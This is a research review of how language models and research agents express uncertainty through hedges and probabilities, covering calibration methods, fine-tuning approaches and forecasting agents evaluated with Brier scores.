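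In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested whether the hedges models write on instruction match how often their answers are correct. They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences and used it to convert the models' hedges into numbers. On a set of difficult factual questions, telling the models to hedge when uncertain cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, but GPT-5's stayed at 0.47.

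The calibration error leaves out questions that a model declined to answer, so part of Claude's improvement could come from declining more of the hard ones. But its hedges also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. With refusals counted as zero confidence, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5. A prompt that works for one model may therefore do almost nothing for another.

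### Fine-tuning on sampled confidence

Fine-tuning can make hedging the default, so that users need not ask for it. Eikema and colleagues create training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A program divides the answer into separate statements. (The researchers skipped this step in practice because nearly all the answers contained only one.)
3. The researchers estimate the confidence of each statement from the model's other answers to the same question.
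4. They choose a hedge that people associate with that confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
5. Another language model works the hedge into the sentence, or a program adds a phrase such as "It is very likely" at the end.

They did this ten times for each of 5,654 questions and trained the model on the results. They didn't need correct answers because they wanted the model to report its confidence, not to improve its knowledge. The trained model can hedge without repeated sampling.

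For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, the faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when the hedges were part of the sentence. A prompt asking for hedges reached only 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Although 0.78 is close to the 0.75 that constant hedging would get, the model varied its wording, using all nine phrases in the researchers' table, from "impossible" to "certain".

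However, 54% of its answers to the main set of questions contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it gave answers such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". This wording is faithful if the model names Michell in only one or two answers out of ten. But it is a strange way to answer a question, and "I don't know" would be clearer, because a reader could easily take the answer as firm knowledge that someone else directed the film.

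Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model under a plain prompt, and by 1.8 to 6.9 points compared with the prompt that asked for hedges, which is the more obvious alternative. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half hours on one high-end chip. Scoring a model on about 1,000 questions cost around $25, because GPT-5 had to compare many pairs of answers.

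In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) handle confidence and wording in separate stages. In the first, the model learns to give each sentence a numerical score close to its sampled confidence. In the second, another language model turns the scores into hedges. A developer can then adapt the wording to a different audience without repeating the first stage, which takes a lot of compute.

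The first stage also rewards the model for accurately predicting its own faithfulness. If an answer has five sentences and four of the scores are close to the sampled confidence, the model is 80% faithful. The researchers ask it to predict this figure. If the answer is better than average, they multiply the faithfulness part of the training signal by 2 minus the square of the prediction error. A correct prediction of 80% doubles this part, while a prediction of 30% multiplies it by 1.75.

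This adjustment improved the results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the training preserved accuracy. Human evaluators preferred the final wording to that of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average. However, the method requires a more complicated training process and a second model to rewrite the output.

### Rewriting with a scored lexicon

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) edit a model's answers without changing the model itself. They first compile a lexicon of hedging phrases. A language model puts each phrase into several sentences, and three other models rate how confident the sentences sound. The lexicon records each phrase's average rating and how much its ratings vary.

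To edit an answer, they estimate the model's confidence, for instance by sampling 20 answers and finding the share that agree. They correct this figure using questions with known answers. If answers with 90% agreement have been right about 60% of the time, the target becomes about 60%. They take the 30 phrases in the lexicon whose averages are closest to the target and select the five that also best match the target's spread. A language model then rewrites the answer using these phrases as a guide.

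When the researchers estimated confidence from agreement between answers, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three question sets. The error fell by 30% to 62% when they fitted the correction on one set and applied it to another. The method worked less well when the rewriting model was given the target distribution without any phrases from the lexicon, which suggests that choosing the right words was part of the difficulty.

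Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", which they measure by how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning the correct answer. This compares the wording with the truth rather than with the model's own confidence. In the example above, the edited answer expresses 60% confidence, while the model's own answers agree 90% of the time. The edit improves calibration by moving the hedge away from the model's own confidence. The 60% figure is more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on the answer, but a researcher studying the model's behaviour may need to know about the 90%.

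The method requires 20 answers per question, an extra model for rewriting, and questions with known answers. The readers in the evaluation were also language models, although Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human ratings.

### Training on readers' forecasts

These methods mostly attach one hedge to one short answer. Band and colleagues had already proposed a method for longer texts in 2024. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition does not require any particular wording, so a text can meet it with hedges, percentages or a list of alternatives.

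The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarized them, with expressions of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the summary would present the first with high confidence and the second as a remote possibility. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

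The second stage was reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. The model wrote a paragraph, the reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question, and the model received as its reward the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. On average, this rule rewards the model most for conveying its confidence honestly. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. If the text leads the reader to assign that answer 60%, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. If the reader assigns it 95% instead, the average falls to −1.23, because the penalty for being wrong is so large.

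With both human and simulated readers, the trained model produced better-calibrated forecasts than versions of Llama trained only for factual accuracy, and it was about as accurate or more accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and short biographies, which the researchers had not used in training.

Many of the expressions were percentages, as in "I estimate with 75% confidence", so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary hedges such as "probably". The readers also had to ignore what they already knew, which professional readers of a market outlook would not do. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on commercial models they can only query.

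### From short answers to forecasts

Most of these tests use trivia or exam questions with short answers that researchers can check immediately. Studying forecasts would require changing both the measures and the training.

Repeated sampling in its usual form would be misleading for forecasts, because it measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, not how probable the outcome is. Suppose a model puts the chance of an interest-rate cut in June at 60%. Asked whether there will be a cut, it may answer "yes" ten times out of ten, because a cut is the more likely outcome. Its sampled confidence would then be 100%, and the method of Eikema and colleagues would teach it to write "certain".

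Researchers would instead have to ask the model for a probability several times and compare the average with the report's wording. However, the model may give a conventional figure, as GPT-4 Turbo seemed to do for earnings forecasts. Researchers could also ask a yes/no question about the event and use the token probability of "yes" as a second estimate. If the two estimates differed widely, it would be unclear which one a faithful hedge should match.

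Many forecasts are also conditional. To check "if oil stays cheap, inflation will probably fall", researchers would need the model's probability that inflation will fall if oil stays cheap, and they could score the statement only if oil stayed cheap. A report may apply one hedge to a whole paragraph or put several in a sentence. Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence and discarded sentences with more, a filter that would remove much ordinary financial prose.

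Measures based on correctness can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. To estimate the marker confidence of a phrase like "fairly certain" to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need almost 90 independent forecasts containing it, and more if the forecasts all concerned the same economy. They could not save time by using values measured on trivia questions, because those values changed so much from one subject to another.

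Fine-tuning on a model's own probabilities could begin immediately because it doesn't require known outcomes. The correction used by Yeh and colleagues and the rewards used by Band and colleagues both need resolved questions. If developers waited a year for each batch of questions to resolve, they might be training a model that they were about to replace. They could instead use events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, provided that nothing in the training data or search results reveals the outcome.

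## Forecasting reports by research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads some of the results and uses them to decide what to look for next. After perhaps 20 or 30 searches, it writes a report. If the user asked for a forecast, the report ends with a prediction, often with a probability. When there is a probability, readers can compare it with the hedges about the same event and score it once the outcome is known.

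Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, found that agents tend to list points for and against, weigh them in prose and then attach a probability without showing where it came from, a process they call narrative aggregation. Their alternative, AuditForecast, makes the agent calculate its forecast step by step.

### Four reports on one share price

One of Cao and colleagues' questions was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026, which they did not. The paper includes the reports of four agents: OpenAI's o3 deep research and o4-mini deep research, and the open-source agent smolagents and AuditForecast, both running GPT-5.4.

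| Agent | Wording of the conclusion | Probability | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini deep research | "significantly more likely than 'No' though not certain" | 75% | 33 |
| o3 deep research | "essentially a coin toss" | 45% | 24 |
| smolagents | "modestly sub-50%" | 43% | 21 |
| AuditForecast | A calculation | 19% | 12 |

The hedges fit the numbers fairly well. On the US intelligence scale, 75% is "likely" and 45% is a "roughly even chance", so a reader who saw only the words could have roughly inferred each agent's forecast. The agents disagreed because their evidence and reasoning differed. The latest price in o4-mini's report was from 13 May, while o3 and smolagents used the previous day's close of $297.84.

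o3's reasoning contains a mistake that the prose makes easy to miss. It assumed that Apple's daily price changes had a standard deviation of about 1% and noted that the shares needed to rise by 0.7%. With a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 24%, but o3 put it at 30–40%. It then suggested that the starting point for a threshold like $300 might be near 50%, mentioned the shares' momentum and the risks in the wider market, and settled on 45%.

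None of this proves that 19% was the best forecast, because one question is too few to judge the agents by.

### A base probability and separate factors

AuditForecast starts with a base probability, which the agent takes from a quantitative model if a suitable one exists. For Apple, the agent used a standard model of share prices with no tendency to rise or fall and a daily standard deviation of 1.53%. With an overnight price of $296.71, the model gave a 23.6% chance of closing above $300.

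The agent then looks for relevant developments that the model leaves out, and merges any that have the same underlying cause. It gives each remaining factor a multiplier, above 1 if the factor makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. These multipliers apply to the odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The base odds for Apple were 0.236 / 0.764, or about 0.308. The agent chose three multipliers:

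- 0.85, because futures on the main share indices had fallen overnight
- 0.78, because Apple had repeatedly risen above $300 during the day but closed above it only once
- 1.12, because of strong earnings and a new share buyback

The final odds were 0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12, or 0.229, which corresponds to a probability of 18.6%.

A reader can dispute any of these steps and work out how much it matters. For instance, the futures had fallen by about midnight and the Apple price came from an hour later, so the base probability probably already reflected some of the fall. Without the factor for that fall, the forecast would be 21%. The starting price matters more, because the same calculation gives 26% with the previous day's close instead of the overnight price.

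The multipliers make the step from prose to number smaller and easier to see, but choosing them is still a matter of judgement. The report explains why the failures to stay above $300 count against another close above it, but not why the multiplier should be 0.78 rather than 0.9.

### Accuracy and cost

In April and May 2026, Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on questions that were still open when the agents answered and that resolved within a week. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each answered 831 questions, of which 562 came from Polymarket and 220 from Kalshi, both prediction markets, and 49 from FutureX, a benchmark for forecasting agents. Gemini 3 Flash answered 709 questions at different times. Each model also answered as an ordinary search agent, which alternates between searching and reasoning before giving a probability.

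The table shows Brier scores for the two markets. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Model and market | Ordinary search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
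| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

Every model did better with AuditForecast, but the gains were moderate. For GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the typical gap between forecast and outcome (the square root of the Brier score) fell from about 37 percentage points to 35. On FutureX, GPT-5.4's Brier score fell from 0.127 to 0.092, while GPT-5.4 mini's hardly changed.

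The tables give no confidence intervals, and many of the questions concerned share prices over the same few weeks, so one market rally could affect many of them at once. The questions also suited the method, since 369 of the 562 Polymarket questions asked whether a value such as a share price would pass a threshold, which is what standard price models are for. On these, GPT-5.4's base probabilities alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved the score only to 0.094. Its full forecasts scored 0.252 on Polymarket's sports questions, no better than answering 50% every time.

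The comparison with deep-research agents used 142 Polymarket questions that resolved in May. AuditForecast had the best Brier score, the lowest cost per question and the fewest searches. Cao and colleagues plot the scores and costs but do not list the figures. o3 and o4-mini are older models than GPT-5.4, so their results are weak evidence about narrative reports as such. The smolagents result is more informative because smolagents ran GPT-5.4, as AuditForecast did, though the two agents differ in more than how they combine evidence.

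A smaller experiment isolated that step on 37 Polymarket events. GPT-5.4 scored 0.076 with the full method and 0.082 when it weighed the same kind of factors in prose. The base probability alone scored 0.080, so weighing the factors in prose did not improve on it. With so few events, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, got the opposite result. Murphy's agent keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. Murphy replayed the evidence for 80 questions and compared the agent's own revisions with a formal calculation. For the calculation, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The agent's revisions lowered the Brier score from about 0.136 to 0.088. The best version of the calculation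 lowered it only to 0.117, even though Murphy had tuned it on the same questions.

AuditForecast's success therefore seems to depend more on the base probability and the rule against overlapping factors than on multiplying odds. Among the events where the agent had merged overlapping factors, removing the rule raised the average number of factors from 1.1 to 2.6 and worsened the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.104. Murphy's calculation had no comparable step for merging evidence with a common cause.

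Cao and colleagues also had a language model review GPT-5.4's factors for share-price questions after the outcomes were known. It judged that 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, and that the agent exaggerated factors much more often than it understated them. The agent also left out some important news it had found. A ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rally on 22 April, but only about half of the forecasts for that day included it as a factor. The reviewing model's percentages are rough because it had access to the outcomes and could mark a sensible factor as wrong when the price moved the other way for another reason.

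### Confidence scores for single statements

A long report contains many claims, and readers cannot tell from one probability at the end which of them are weak. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that adds a confidence score, such as 3 or 8, to individual statements. The agent divides a topic into sections and each section into questions. A search model answers the questions, and GPT-4o plans and writes the report.

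A small component of the search model produces the scores. It takes the model's internal state as input and outputs a single number, which it updates as the model reasons, searches and reads. The developers trained the component together with the rest of the model to improve both accuracy and confidence. Yuan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, rather than the probability that the final answer is correct.

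In one example, the model searched for the investment principles of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping. Its confidence was 3 after the first search and rose to 8 when it opened one of the results. But it read only one sentence there, which the search results had already shown in full, so the increase did not come from new evidence.

Long reports have no reference answers, so Yuan and colleagues tested parts of the system separately. The search model correctly answered 61.6% of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 54.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a benchmark of search questions, its normalized calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36 but still large. On a third benchmark, the full reports scored 34.1 for quality, compared with 48.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. None of these tests shows whether statements scored 8 are true more often than statements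 scored 3.

The remaining evidence is a case study of a report on three investors. Yuan and colleagues write that the agent consistently gives higher scores to claims with objective support, such as quantitative data, and lower scores to abstract ones. Their own sample contradicts this. The statement that Coca-Cola made up 11.07% of Berkshire Hathaway's portfolio, which anyone could look up, scored 3, while the statement that patience and long-term value are "paramount" for Duan scored 8. They also write that the method significantly increases users' trust, but they report no test with users, and more trust would do harm if the scores were wrong. Having people verify 50 statements at each score would be a much better check.

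*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident agents' whole answers sound. GPT-5 graded the confidence of answers to debate questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and its grades correlated fairly well with human annotators' grades (0.72 on 100 answers). Deep-research agents were less likely than ordinary AI search engines to give one-sided answers in the most confident tone. Yet 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep-research mode and 94.8% from Microsoft Copilot's were still one-sided, so a more cautious tone did not mean that an answer covered both sides.

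### Numbers, words or both

The strongest argument for numbers is that researchers can score them. Cao and colleagues could compare their agents because every report ended in a probability. With hedges instead, they would have had to rely on readers' estimates, as researchers did for intelligence reports.

Numbers can also prevent serious misunderstandings. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Numbers also seem no harder than hedges for models to learn. When Eikema and colleagues trained a model to report its confidence as a number, it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for faithfulness, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for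 their models that used hedges.

The main objection to numerical forecasts, raised by some of Kent's colleagues, is that numbers suggest false precision. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words by saying that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Results from research agents partly support this objection. Cao and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list its evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights however it liked. It almost always started at 50% without justification, then added and subtracted. These forecasts were fully numerical but less accurate than AuditForecast's (0.124 against 0.115 on Polymarket). Even AuditForecast's numbers are less exact than they look. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question five times, the standard deviation of its forecasts averaged 4 percentage points, so the difference between 19% and 22% means little.

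A stated probability may contain no more information than a plain yes or no. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated share returns. The agents had to build a forecasting model, judge whether it would beat the historical average over the next 360 months, and state a probability.

| Agent's model | Average probability when it concluded "yes" | Share of those conclusions that were right |
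|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

All four were overconfident, though by how much depends on how many of the simulated series contained a real pattern, which Liu chose. Once Liu knew an agent's conclusion, the probability the agent stated barely helped to predict whether the forecasting model would succeed. The conclusions also depended on the prompt. With the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 concluded "yes" 32% of the time when told that success was very unlikely, and 61% of the time when told that earlier research had found a real signal.

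A forecaster can use words to explain a probability. Murphy describes a forecast of whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent stayed at 65% for several searches, then dropped to 28% in its final answer without finding anything new. It had combined two earlier clues that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw. A reader who knew how often WorldAtlas updates its maps could use this explanation to correct the forecast, but could not do so from "28%" alone.

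A single number also doesn't show how firm the estimate is. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) turn a model's probability into a range of plausible probabilities. They trained a small model to estimate the spread of this range from past outcomes and from how much human forecasts varied. The spread predicted forecasting errors better than the confidence models stated in words or numbers. This method addresses vagueness, but it still gives no reasons for the forecast.

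The best solution is probably to give a number for the likelihood and use words for what it rests on. An invented report on Apple might read:

- The chance that Apple closes above $300 today is about 20%. It closed at $297.84 yesterday and has finished above $300 only once. A strong opening for technology shares would raise this estimate.

Including "it is unlikely that" would add almost nothing here. Hedges are still useful in the explanation, for example when the agent is unsure why the shares fell, and for claims too loosely defined to score. Putting a percentage after every sentence would make a report tedious and suggest that the agent had estimated each percentage carefully.

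Human forecasters who hedge more in their explanations tend to make better forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate users in its data from Good Judgment Open, a site where people give a percentage and can explain it. The accurate group expressed uncertainty more often. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of good forecasters, while "it will be" was typical of poor ones. The hedges may add no information beyond the percentages, because someone who gives a moderate percentage will tend to write a more hedged explanation.

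No published study seems to have counted hedges in matched forecasts by people and research agents, or scored the worded claims in agents' reports against outcomes. Researchers could start with the deep-research reports that Cao and colleagues collected, because each has a final probability and a known outcome to compare with readers' estimates.
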